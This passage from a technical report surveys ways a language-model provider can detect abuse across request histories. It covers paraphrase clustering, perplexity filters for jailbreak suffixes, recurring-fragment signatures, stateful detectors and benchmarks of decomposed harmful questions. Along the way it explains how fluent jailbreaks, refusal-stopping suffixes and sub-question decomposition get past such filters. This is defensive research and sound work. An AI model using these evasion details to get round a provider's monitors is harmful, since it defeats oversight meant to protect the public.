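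Cui and colleagues describe a way to estimate how many wrong matches remain with little extra computation. The software sends a random share φ of its matches to a slower, more reliable check. If that check finds *A* errors, the expected number among the unchecked matches is *A* × (1 − φ)/φ. With 2% of matches checked and 30 errors found, the estimate is 1,470 errors among the rest. The estimate stays unbiased even when the traffic changes over time, which is useful because a threshold calibrated on last month's requests can be badly wrong this month.

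### Requests in several languages

Word overlap works poorly for matching text across languages. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared answers to the same questions in Norwegian and English. Across 340 pairs, the average Jaccard similarity of their keywords was 0.017. Multilingual embeddings gave much higher average similarities, roughly 0.82 to 0.86 for most of the models and subjects tested, though those averages also include pairs in the same language.

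A harder test is to find a sentence's true translation among distractors written to resemble it. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) tested embedding models on this task, and the models it lists succeeded about 88 to 92% of the time on average.

Search results get worse when a pool mixes two languages, as a provider's stored requests do. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) tested a popular multilingual model on a pool of English and Chinese texts. On a score for the first ten results, English queries got 29.2 and Chinese queries got 0.5. After extra training to align the languages, the scores were 61.6 and 55.9. Without such training, a flood of paraphrases in two languages could easily appear as two smaller clusters. Translating everything into one language first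 may be simpler.

Accuracy in less common languages is uncertain, partly because the tests themselves may be unreliable. *PTEB* (2025) used a language model to write paraphrases for testing embeddings, and people rated how well the paraphrases kept the meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.05, but in Hausa it was 3.34, and 13% of the Hausa pairs received a zero.

### From neighbours to clusters

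The simplest way to form clusters is to link every pair of neighbours and treat each connected set as a cluster. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* does this with training documents. The method is fast, but one wrong link merges two groups. The home-address question might link to the office-address question, which might link to a question about the office's opening hours, putting all three in one cluster. The risk grows with the number of requests. Requiring each member to be close to the cluster's centre prevents long chains but also splits a varied set of paraphrases into several clusters. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), high similarity thresholds produced many clusters too small to be useful, and low ones grouped diverse prompts together.

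Anthropic's Clio uses a model to describe each conversation, for example by its topic, then embeds the descriptions and groups them by k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The abuse it found included a large cluster of accounts that used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. Some of the networks it found used formats that simple string matching would have missed.

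The 94% figure applies to topics, which are too broad to identify a flood. "Finding a private person's address" would cover requests about Jane Roe and everybody else. A provider could instead have the model describe the fact that a complete answer would contain, here Jane Roe's street address. The envelope question and a Norwegian translation should then get the same description as the original, and the office question should get a different one. This method would be subject to the model's mistakes, and Anthropic warns that its summaries can include invented details or miss what a user only implies.

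### Measuring a cluster

Four measures turn a principal's clusters into something a rule can use:

- The largest cluster's share is the number of requests in it divided by all the principal's requests.
- The number of distinct wordings is how many different texts the cluster contains after cleaning, so that automatic retries count once.
- The spread of answers sought is how many different facts or outputs the cluster's requests ask for.
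- The refused-neighbour share is the proportion of the cluster's members that lie close to requests the model or a filter refused.

Suppose that a bank's help desk runs on a language model, and 3,000 customers ask in their own words why the bank declined their card. One cluster dominates the traffic, it contains thousands of wordings, and they all seek the same explanation, so the help desk matches the Jane Roe flood on those three measures. Closeness to refused requests distinguishes the two, because the model answers the customers' questions but has refused most of the requests in a flood.

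A definition that counts every request near any refusal would lose that advantage, because models refuse inconsistently. Kireyev found hundreds of near-identical prompts in chat logs, including exact duplicates, that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Anonto and colleagues built about 10,000 harmless but slightly risky-sounding prompts in groups of paraphrases, and GPT-4o mini refused 3.8% of them. If a permitted product asks a question like these and the model refuses at random at that rate, a request with a hundred close neighbours has a 98% chance of having at least one refused neighbour. The definition would therefore make the product's traffic look like a flood.

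A safer rule is to count a request only if the model refused at least half of its ten nearest neighbours. If a model refused 3.8% of harmless requests at random, fewer than one harmless request in 50,000 would meet that condition. But Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the same harmless prompts, and at that rate about 87% of harmless requests would meet it. A provider therefore has to measure how often its model refuses harmless requests before choosing the cut-off.

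Ordinary users also reword refused requests. In the pool with many empty messages, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request. Kireyev sampled that pool for risky prompts, so the rate is probably lower elsewhere. Four rewordings after a refusal are unremarkable. The refused-neighbour share is hard to interpret without the number of wordings.

The table uses invented numbers to compare three principals on these measures. The labelling job uses the model to check each review of one kettle for complaints about delivery. The evaluation run sends the model each of 1,200 benchmark questions ten times.

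| Measure (invented numbers) | Flood | Labelling job | Evaluation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in a week | 3,000 | 50,000 | 12,000 |
| Largest cluster's share of requests | 93% | 80% | 4% |
| Distinct wordings in that cluster | 2,760 | 39,500 | 48 |
| Distinct answers sought in that cluster | 1 | 39,500 | 48 |
| Refused-neighbour share in that cluster | 95% | 0% | 2% |

The largest cluster's share hardly distinguishes the flood from the labelling job, because reviews of the same kettle resemble each other. Dividing the number of wordings by the number of answers works better. The flood has 2,760 wordings for one answer, while the other two have one wording per answer. The 2% in the evaluation run is a single question that the model refuses every time. The people-search firm that tests its assistant each night would still match the flood on every row.

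To score the principal, the provider can convert all the measures into one log-likelihood ratio. It should do this once for the cluster, not once for each request, because 2,760 wordings from one script are far from independent. Suppose half of all floods, and one in 10,000 ordinary principals, produce measures like those in the flood column. The cluster then adds ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5, to the principal's total. That is strong evidence, but it is less than the 11.4 needed for one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary principals, so the provider would also need other evidence, such as links between accounts.

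### Cost per million requests

Sketches and embeddings both take little storage. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* gives the size of a document's sketch as a few hundred bytes, so sketches of a million requests would take a few hundred megabytes. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, the size Kireyev used, takes about 4 kilobytes at four bytes per number, or 4.1 gigabytes for a million requests.

The computing is also cheap, except where a language model has to read the text. Kireyev estimates that embedding about 30,000 prompts through a commercial service costs well under a dollar, which implies less than about $35 per million. Using a model to label which answers are refusals cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or $300 per million, and two such labellers agreed on only 89% of answers. A provider's own filters already record what they block, so it needs these labels only for refusals that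 the model writes itself. A full Clio run, with descriptions and cluster titles, cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, or about $490 per million. A provider could hash and embed everything and pay for descriptions only in clusters that are already large.

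## Finding recurring suffixes and fixed fragments

Requests that share a suffix can differ in everything else, so software that groups requests by meaning tends to put them in different clusters. The same happens when a sender inserts a fixed block of text in the middle of otherwise different requests.

A long fragment shared by two requests is a useful signal because people seldom write the same sixty words independently. The fragment almost certainly has a common source, such as a template, a software library, a web page that both senders copied from, or one person with several accounts. Senders usually attach the same fragment to every request for an ordinary reason, such as wanting answers in a certain format, but some do so because they believe it stops the model from refusing.

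Some of these fragments are jumbles of word pieces and punctuation, which a provider can spot in a single request. Researchers have written software that searches for strings that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and it typically produces such jumbles. Other fragments are ordinary sentences, which stand out only when the provider compares many requests.

### Strings that do not read as language

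Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text *x* of *t* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σᵢ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. This works poorly when most of the prompt is ordinary. Suppose 180 tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before a 20-token jumble with a perplexity of 5,000. The formula averages logarithms, so the whole prompt scores only about 35. A sliding-window filter instead scores short stretches, perhaps ten tokens at a time, and flags the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. Here it would find a stretch that scores about 5,000 and show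 where the jumble is, so the provider could search the principal's other requests for the same string.

Two papers tested such filters in 2023. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, an openly available model. They used published software to make 1,407 prompts with machine-made suffixes, and added 79 prompts that people had written to get around a model's refusals. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the prompts with machine-made suffixes scored above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997.

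Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most were very short, and they contained code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, irregular symbols or words in other languages. A pasted table of part numbers or a request in a language rare in GPT-2's training data would probably score high too.

Length helped to separate these prompts from the attacks, because a machine-made suffix comes after a complete request and makes the prompt long. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and their published accuracy scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary test prompts. The classifier could easily do worse on live traffic, because most of the ordinary prompts came from datasets for training and testing models. Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to real use.

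Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-prompt and ten-token window filters with five openly available chat models. They set each threshold at the highest score among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would be flagged without a suffix. Both filters caught nearly every machine-generated suffix. But on average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions from a standard test set, and the window filter flagged 8.9%. The window filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model that computed the probabilities.

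Those false positive rates are per request, and the rate per principal would be far higher if one flagged request were enough to flag a principal. At 6.3%, a principal who sends a hundred independent requests has a 99.8% chance of at least one flag. Real requests are not independent, so the flags would fall mostly on programmers and other people whose normal work contains text the model rates as improbable. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten harmless requests. They saw more promise in using the filter within "a larger moderation campaign to identify malicious users".

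A provider also has to set a new threshold whenever it changes the scoring model. *Baseline Defenses* used a separate threshold for each model, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. The figure of 997 therefore applies only to GPT-2.

More recently, the Google paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity threshold against hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as an e-mail. The threshold worked extremely well when the instructions were unreadable strings and poorly when a person could read them. This check may add almost no computation, because a model calculates token probabilities anyway.

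In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey filters placed around language models. They class perplexity among the early methods and regard it as limited to unreadable suffixes. They describe a move towards filters that judge whether a request is harmful and, more recently, towards language models that reason about what the user wants. *DecipherGuard* (2025) still includes a perplexity filter among the four existing filters it compares. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in a different survey also titled *SoK*, list the perplexity filter but leave it out of the five defences they benchmark.

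*Broken-Token* (2025) calls perplexity the classical approach and proposes counting characters per token instead. Tokenizers usually keep a common word as one token and break an unfamiliar string into several short ones. A jumbled string therefore has few characters per token, and a provider can calculate this ratio without running a language model.

Fluent text escapes perplexity filters: Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of the 23 human-written attacks in its test set, and Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, recorded no detections in 3,000 records of fluent prompts. (The records come from only 100 prompts, which they counted once for each of six models and five thresholds.)

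### Ordinary sentences that recur

Perplexity averages over a passage's length, so a fluent passage can have low perplexity and still be extremely improbable as a whole. At a perplexity of 20, a model assigns a particular sixty-token passage a probability of 20⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸. When the same passage appears in two requests, chance is not a plausible explanation, however natural the passage sounds.

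Alon and Kamfonas's data include a few prompts that string matching would catch but a perplexity filter could miss. Their attack software starts its search from a default suffix of repeated punctuation marks, and some of the prompts still carried it. These prompts had a perplexity below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. The default suffix did not work as an attack in their tests, but its presence suggests that somebody is running the software, and a search for the exact string would find it.

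A provider can find shared endings that it does not know in advance by using a prefix tree, which stores sequences so that those with the same beginning share a path. The software reverses each request before storing it, which turns endings into beginnings. "Please reply in French" becomes "French in reply please", and "Write the letter in French" becomes "French in letter the write". The reversed requests share a path for their first two words. At each step along a path, the software counts the requests that share the ending so far, the principals that sent them, and how many of those requests the model refused.

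Suppose that some requests end with a forty-word description of a green lamp in a window, followed by nothing else, and that the description closes with "thank you for your help". The counts along that path might look like this:

| Length of shared ending (invented numbers) | Requests | Principals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 41,000 | 9,200 |
| 10 words | 1,803 | 7 |
| 40 words | 1,800 | 6 |
| 41 words (most common version) | 35 | 2 |

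Thousands of customers end their requests with the same five polite words. The number of requests sharing an ending hardly changes as the ending grows from 10 words to 40, then drops sharply at 41, where the differing bodies of the requests begin. The provider can infer that the fragment is 40 words long. To save storage, the provider can skip the tree and keep only four hashes per request, covering its last 10, 20, 40 and 80 words, but this gives the fragment's length less exactly.

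The tree misses a fragment in the middle of a request, or one with a date or a name after it. A suffix array can find these. It lists every position in the stored requests, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so two copies of a passage end up next to each other wherever they came from. The software then counts the opening words each pair of neighbours shares and reports the long overlaps. A million requests of 200 tokens have 200 million positions, which take up 800 megabytes at four bytes each, plus the text itself. Inserting new requests into such a large sorted list is awkward, so a provider would probably rebuild the array every night and use the tree for live traffic.

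Both methods need exact matches, and a single changed word near the end sends a request down a different path in the tree. The provider can easily remove some differences beforehand by ignoring capitalization and spacing and replacing every number and date with a placeholder. For the rest, it can compare endings by their three-word shingles, the runs of consecutive words also used to find near-copies of whole requests. A sixty-word ending has 58 shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, which leaves 55 in common out of 61 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.90. The ten-word question about Jane Roe's address fell to 0.55 after one added word. Small edits therefore lower the similarity of long fragments much less than that of short questions, so a provider can set a strict threshold without missing many long fragments. If a sender rewords the fragment completely each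 time, only a comparison of embeddings is likely to connect the requests.

### Weighting by rarity

Most shared endings are innocent, and the commonest ones are nearly always so. An ending that thousands of unrelated customers use is probably a template or the default setting of a software library. Search engines have a similar problem with words such as "the", which appear in almost every document and say little about any of them. Their usual solution is to weight each word by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain it. A provider can do the same with principals:

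rarity weight = ln(*N*/*n*)

Here *N* is the number of principals and *n* is the number who have used the fragment. Before counting, the provider should merge accounts it knows are linked. Otherwise one organisation with three hundred accounts would look like three hundred independent customers, and its private fragment would seem popular.

The table compares three fragments at a provider with a million principals, where the model refuses 1% of all requests. The first is an instruction to return the answer as JSON. The second is the description of the lamp, which is neutral but has no obvious purpose at the end of a request. The third is a notice a firm's software adds to every question about the firm's staff handbook.

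| Measure (invented numbers) | JSON instruction | Lamp description | Handbook notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | 40,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Requests | 6,000,000 | 1,800 | 22,000 |
| Refused requests | 24,000 (0.4%) | 1,260 (70%) | 110 (0.5%) |
| Rarity weight | 3.2 | 12.0 | 12.4 |

The JSON instruction accounts for nineteen times as many refusals as the lamp description, so ranking fragments by number of refusals would put the wrong one first. Ranking by rarity alone would also fail, because the handbook notice is the rarest of the three. A simple score that uses both rarity and refusals multiplies a fragment's rarity weight by the natural logarithm of its refusal rate divided by the overall rate, and is set to zero if the fragment's rate is below the overall rate. The lamp description then scores 12.0 × ln(70), or about 51, and the other two score zero. The score is not a probability and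 only ranks fragments for somebody to read.

The provider should also require a minimum number of requests. Suppose two million different endings each occur in exactly three requests. If every request had an independent 1% chance of refusal, about 600 of those endings would have at least two refusals by luck. The lamp description's 1,260 refusals out of 1,800 requests are far too many to be luck, although they might all come from one script.

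A widely used fragment can also be a sign of misuse, because people post prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals and strangers copy them. Xu and colleagues observe that most such prompts still depend on human-written strategies, which often reuse fixed patterns and are therefore easier to detect. If 5,000 principals had copied one of these prompts, and the model refused half of their requests, its rarity weight would be only 5.3. Its combined score would still be about 21, well above the scores of the JSON instruction and the handbook notice. A low rarity weight should therefore lower a fragment's place in the queue without removing it.

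Fragments that stop the model from refusing are harder to find than fragments that fail, because the requests that carry them would have few refusals and the combined score might be zero. The provider can look for them by removing the fragment from each request and running its filter on what remains. If the filter flags 70% of the bare requests, but the model answered nearly all of them with the fragment attached, that is a reason to investigate the fragment at once. The same check clears the handbook notice, because questions about annual leave are harmless with or without it.

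New software causes a different kind of false alarm. When a new version of a library changes the default ending it adds to prompts, the first six customers to install it share a fragment that nobody else uses. The fragment's rarity weight falls within days as more customers upgrade, provided that the detection system keeps recalculating it. Until then, the refusal rate is a better guide to misuse than the rarity weight.

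### Turning a fragment into a signature

Once an analyst has read a sample of the requests and confirmed that a fragment accompanies abuse, the provider can store it as a signature, a pattern that software looks for in new requests. The analyst has to choose which part to store, because "Thank you for your help" would match requests from thousands of innocent people, and an exact match on all forty words would miss a copy with a typing error. The provider can test a proposed signature by running it over last month's traffic from trusted customers and counting the matches. The entry should also record the date, the evidence behind it and how many edits the software may ignore.

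Signatures take little compute to run, and an analyst can see exactly why one matched. Wang and colleagues say that rule-based filters in general have both advantages, but may falter when a new technique departs from the known patterns. An old signature can also lose its value without any new technique, because abusers may stop using the fragment while innocent people begin to use it. For example, a researcher might quote it in a paper, or someone might add it to a public test set that developers then run against their own products.

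The log-likelihood ratio measures the decline. Suppose that at first 10% of abusive principals and one in 100,000 ordinary principals use the fragment. A match then adds ln(10,000), or about 9.2, to a principal's running total. A year later, after publication, 2% of abusive principals and one in 1,000 ordinary ones might use it, so a match would add only ln(20), or about 3.0. A provider that kept the old weight would strongly suspect every developer who ran the test set.

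The provider can estimate the current weight by having analysts review a random sample of matches every month. If there are too few matches to review, it can reduce the weight on a fixed schedule, for example by half every ninety days without a confirmed case. A signature with a weight near zero can leave the live system, but keeping it in an archive takes almost no storage, and people sometimes go back to old prompts.

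Even at its strongest, the signature in this example should not be enough to decide a case, because its weight of 9.2 is below the earlier threshold of 11.4. The provider should count the fragment once per principal, as with the courier firm's template, so repetition cannot make up the difference.

Some innocent principals will also match far more often than any abuser. For example, a company that moderates a forum may use the model to check whether suspicious posts break the rules. If the forum's members share the lamp description in their posts, the company will send it to the provider hundreds of times a day.

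## Controlled experiments on request histories

Researchers tested stateful detection on image classifiers before they applied it to language models. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog". Someone who can only send pictures and read the labels can still search for an altered dog photograph that looks unchanged to people but gets the label "cat". The search takes thousands of queries, most of them slight alterations of an earlier one, so the request history resembles a paraphrase flood.

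### Altered pictures

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) kept a buffer of each user's recent queries, storing 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself. They trained a small neural network to compute these numbers so that a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy would get similar ones. For every new query, the detector computed the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same user and raised an alarm if that average fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of a standard set of training pictures, sent in random order, would cause an alarm.

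Chen and colleagues ran two published attacks against the detector. Both eventually succeeded every time, but one needed about 325,000 queries on average and caused 6,377 alarms, while the other needed about 14,700 queries and caused 288. Each attack caused about one alarm per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its buffer after each alarm, so it caught the attacks almost as early as it could. They proposed cancelling the account at each alarm, which would force an attacker to open hundreds of accounts to produce one altered image.

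The 0.1% is a rate per query, so an innocent user who sent a thousand pictures would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once if flags were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real service may need a lower rate.

Banning accounts deters attackers only if new accounts are hard to get. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers have many accounts, so their software compares each submitted image with earlier images from every account and rejects the query instead of banning the sender. The method resembles the MinHash signatures used for text. The software rounds the pixel values to remove tiny changes, hashes every run of 20 or 50 consecutive values, and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It flags an image that shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier image. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and Li and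 colleagues suggest deleting them every day or two.

Researchers tried five attacks on four sets of pictures, and the software detected every attack before it succeeded. It first flagged four of the attacks after two to seven queries on average, and it flagged at least 95% of all their queries. The fifth attack changes its pictures more slowly towards the goal, and the software flagged between 62% and 95% of its queries. The software wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of innocent pictures. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

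Li and colleagues also ran the earlier detector and found that it flagged less than 2% of attack queries. This figure greatly understates how well the detector works, because it needs 50 queries to compare and starts over after each alarm, so it can't flag more than about 2%. The two designs mainly differ in how the service responds. One alarm is enough to ban an account, but a service that rejects individual queries needs an alarm on nearly every attack query.

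Both detectors also depend on a threshold. When Li and colleagues lowered theirs from 25 shared hashes to 15, to catch attacks that alter a picture more heavily, false positives on one set of small photographs rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. Engineers usually choose such thresholds by trial and error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these similarity rules, so tuning the threshold cannot remove the trade-off entirely.

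The low false positive rates do not carry over to text. Blacklight works because innocent users almost never send nearly identical images, but near-copies are common among ordinary prompts, as the WildChat sample showed. A text version that compared requests across all accounts would constantly match requests from unrelated users.

### Copied models

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem closer to distillation, in which a client sends a classifier many pictures and trains a copy on the labels. For each new picture, the detector records the distance to the nearest earlier picture from the same client that received the same label. It then checks whether these distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so it does not need any two queries to be close.

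Distances between randomly chosen pictures roughly follow a bell curve. Someone trying to copy the model by generating artificial pictures at fixed steps from earlier ones adds spikes to that curve. The detector uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely the distances fit a bell curve with a statistic *W* between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold. The detector runs the test only after it has collected at least 100 distances.

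On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks without a false alarm, two of them within 130 queries and the third after 5,560. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Catching all four required a threshold of 0.94, which caused false alarms in 0.1% of the 50-query chunks into which Juuti and colleagues divided the innocent traffic. Each simulated client sent 120 chunks, so if alarms were independent, about one innocent client in nine would trigger a false alarm.

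The 0.1% excludes one kind of client that Juuti and colleagues also simulated, a car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. They used 207 sequences of 30 pictures. This traffic caused many false alarms at the 0.94 threshold, because pictures were much closer to each other within a sequence than across sequences. They concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

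Later work found that such detectors work less well against adversaries who adapt. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting several newer kinds of copying.

### A benchmark for language models

Testing a monitor that reads a user's history requires tasks that models refuse and that are too hard for a user to complete with a weaker model instead. When Brown and colleagues first published their benchmark in June 2025, existing question sets usually failed to meet one of these requirements. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a user had almost no refusals to get around. Other sets contained requests that models refuse, but a weak, freely available model could answer most of them.

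Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, which required several strong models to agree on the answer. Claude refused 1,227 of those. After the researchers removed questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions remained. The same process produced another 15 on cybersecurity. (An appendix reports 7,500 biology candidates over three rounds, rather than 4,800, but also ends with 50 questions.) The benchmark treats the answer the models agreed on as correct, so it includes any mistakes they share.

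Splitting these questions into sub-questions obtained many answers that the models would not give directly, though the gain was smaller in cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues also trained Llama-Guard-3-8B, the ready-made filter, on a fifth of the prompts and tested it again. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for jailbreak prompts, which disguise a refused question, and from 0.60 to 0.76 for sub-questions, which remained much harder to recognise one at a time. These conditions favoured the filter, because one model wrote all the training and test prompts, whereas a provider seldom has labelled examples of future abuse.

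Sub-questions were labelled unsafe if they came from refused questions and safe if they came from original WMDP questions, regardless of their own content. The "innocent" traffic therefore consisted entirely of questions on hazardous subjects. This makes the test harder than finding an abuser among people who ask for recipes, but reasonably similar to distinguishing an abuser from a microbiologist.

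### Judging the user

Brown and colleagues then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests and tried two ways of judging them. One, a rolling window, gives a classifier only the user's most recent requests, about thirty. It worked when harmful requests made up a large share of an abuser's history but failed when they were rare, because too few were in the window at once.

The alternative is a buffer that keeps the 30 requests that the trained filter scored as most harmful, however old they are. A language model then reads the 30 together, looks for a pattern of misuse and labels the user harmful or harmless. The check takes relatively little compute, since it adds one model call to each request.

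The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judge was Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the judge was the trained filter. The filter was better at judging single requests but gained little from seeing thirty at once, so a provider should probably choose its judge by testing candidates on request histories.

An appendix reports precision, the share of flags that were correct, at the setting that catches 90% of the abuse:

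| Share of an abuser's requests that are harmful | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues probably exaggerate the difference when they say that the buffer dramatically outperforms the filter. The buffer does keep its precision when each abuser sends fewer harmful requests, while the filter loses most of its own. But the filter's precision falls roughly in line with the share of requests that are harmful, which suggests that it was calculated over requests. The buffer classifies users, and the share of users who are abusive stays the same when each abuser sends fewer harmful requests.

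The last row is especially hard to interpret. At a rate of 1 harmful request in 4,000, more than nine in ten abusers would have sent no harmful requests if the histories were no longer than 400 requests. The buffer could then have detected 90% of abusers only by flagging nearly everyone.

The appendix has columns headed "FPR", for false positive rate, but every entry equals one minus the precision, which is the share of flags that were wrong. For the buffer at this setting, that share is 81–87%. Calculating the share of innocent users whom the buffer flags from the precision would require knowing how many of the simulated users were abusive. Brown and colleagues add that an adaptive adversary can still raise the false positive rate of every classifier they tried. Their defences also assume that the provider can link all of a user's sessions, which is harder when people rotate accounts.

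### Scoring a conversation without a model

Some companies put a proxy, a program that checks every request, between their software and the language model. Calling a second model for each check would add cost and delay. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a formula that needs only text matching and arithmetic.

The proxy searches each user message for phrases in several suspicious categories, such as claims that an administrator has given permission. Each category has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a message's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The whole conversation then scores

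min(1, *P* + 0.45 × *M* + 0.15 × (*C* − 1) + *B*)

where *P* is the highest score of any message, *M* is the share of messages with at least one match, *C* is the number of different categories matched, and *B* stands for two possible bonuses. (The *C* term is zero if nothing matches.) The proxy blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

Suppose the last of four messages scores 0.3 and the others score 0. The total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the proxy allows the request. If all four messages score 0.5 in the same category, the total is 0.95 and the proxy blocks the request. A weighted average would give the second conversation 0.5 however long it continued, so it would never reach a threshold of 0.7.

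One bonus adds 0.2 when the scores rise over at least three messages in a row. The other, a small flood detector, adds 0.7 when at least three consecutive pairs of user messages have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 on three-word shingles. That bonus is enough to block the request without other evidence. The detector would miss most of the Jane Roe flood because it skips messages of fewer than 20 tokens and relies on word overlap.

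The formula uses the share of messages that match, not the number, despite having "accumulation" in its name. Two matching messages out of two score the same as two hundred out of two hundred, whereas the running total in a sequential test would keep rising. This matters little in a short chat, but it makes the formula a poor choice for a principal's history over several months.

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. Nearly all of the 10,066 harmless ones were real and came from WildChat. Of the 588 artificial attacks, nine were handcrafted, and Corll assembled the rest from sentences in a public collection of adversarial prompts. The formula caught 534 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations (1.20%). The false positives included role-play, creative writing and ordinary discussions of what AI can do.

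The 90.8% is probably too high. Corll took the attack sentences from four of the categories that the detector searches for, so the test partly measures whether the detector finds what its categories describe. Corll also reports tuning the formula on separate conversations, but the chart of the tuning results shows the same totals as the final test (588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations).

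Artificial data also affected the tuning results. Raising the weight on *M* from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%. At 0.4, a conversation that matches a category with weight 0.3 in every message scores exactly 0.7, and many of the assembled attacks had that form. Real abuse is unlikely to be so uniform. On two other collections, where the attackers use innocuous wording throughout, the formula detected no attacks. Corll considers such attacks undetectable by phrase matching and leaves both collections out of the results.

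### Real traffic and separate sessions

*LPDetective* (Luo, Shen and Wu) used a sample of 118,000 real messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot on one day in March 2024. The software groups messages by technical traits of the sender and counts the single-character edits needed to turn one message into another. It then clusters messages that are only a few edits apart and writes a template for each cluster, with gaps where the messages differ. One template matched requests for phrasal verbs that differed only in the number of verbs and a letter. The software checks new messages against the stored templates.

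Bing's existing rules, which use signals such as mouse movements and the reputation of network addresses, labelled 28.2% of the messages as automated. The templates found 93.4% of the automated messages in the test. Luo and colleagues also report an "accuracy" of 94.6% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.0%. These figures are consistent only if the 94.6% is the precision. In that case, the templates flagged about 2% of the messages from people.

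This study treats automation itself as abuse. That may be reasonable for a free chat page, where programs use up computing power meant for people. But nearly all API customers use programs to send their requests, so the same rule would flag legitimate services, such as a website that polishes cover letters.

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tested detection across separate sessions. The researchers split each of 24 real cyber-incident campaigns into fragments and added matching harmless sessions as cover. A judge that reads one prompt at a time performs close to chance on this material, but they designed the material to have that effect, so the result is weak evidence about such judges in general. Seven detectors that used the connections between a user's sessions reached event-level F1 scores of 0.88–0.96. Three of the seven were older, simpler methods, so the signal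 must have been fairly easy to find. It may be just as easy to find in live abuse, or it may come from the way the researchers built the sessions.

The false positive rates of these designs are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Design | Unit judged | History used | Innocent traffic | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Query | One user's queries since the last alarm | Standard pictures in random order | 0.1% of queries, set in advance |
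| Li and colleagues | Query | All accounts' queries, usually for a day or two | Standard test pictures | Under 0.1% of queries |
| Juuti and colleagues | Client's stream | At least 100 distances | Simulated clients, 6,000 pictures each | 0–0.6% of 50-query chunks, but many more for the car |
| Brown and colleagues, buffer | User | 30 highest-scoring of 10–400 requests | Sub-questions from WMDP | No rate per user; 81–87% of flags wrong at 90% recall |
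| Corll | Conversation | All user messages in it | Mostly real WildChat conversations | 1.20% of conversations |
| Luo and colleagues | Message | Templates from earlier messages | Real Copilot messages labelled human | About 2% of messages (calculated) |
| Mehta and colleagues | Event | One user's separate sessions | Cover sessions made for the test | Included in the F1 score of 0.88–0.96 |

### Why similarity rules miss decomposition

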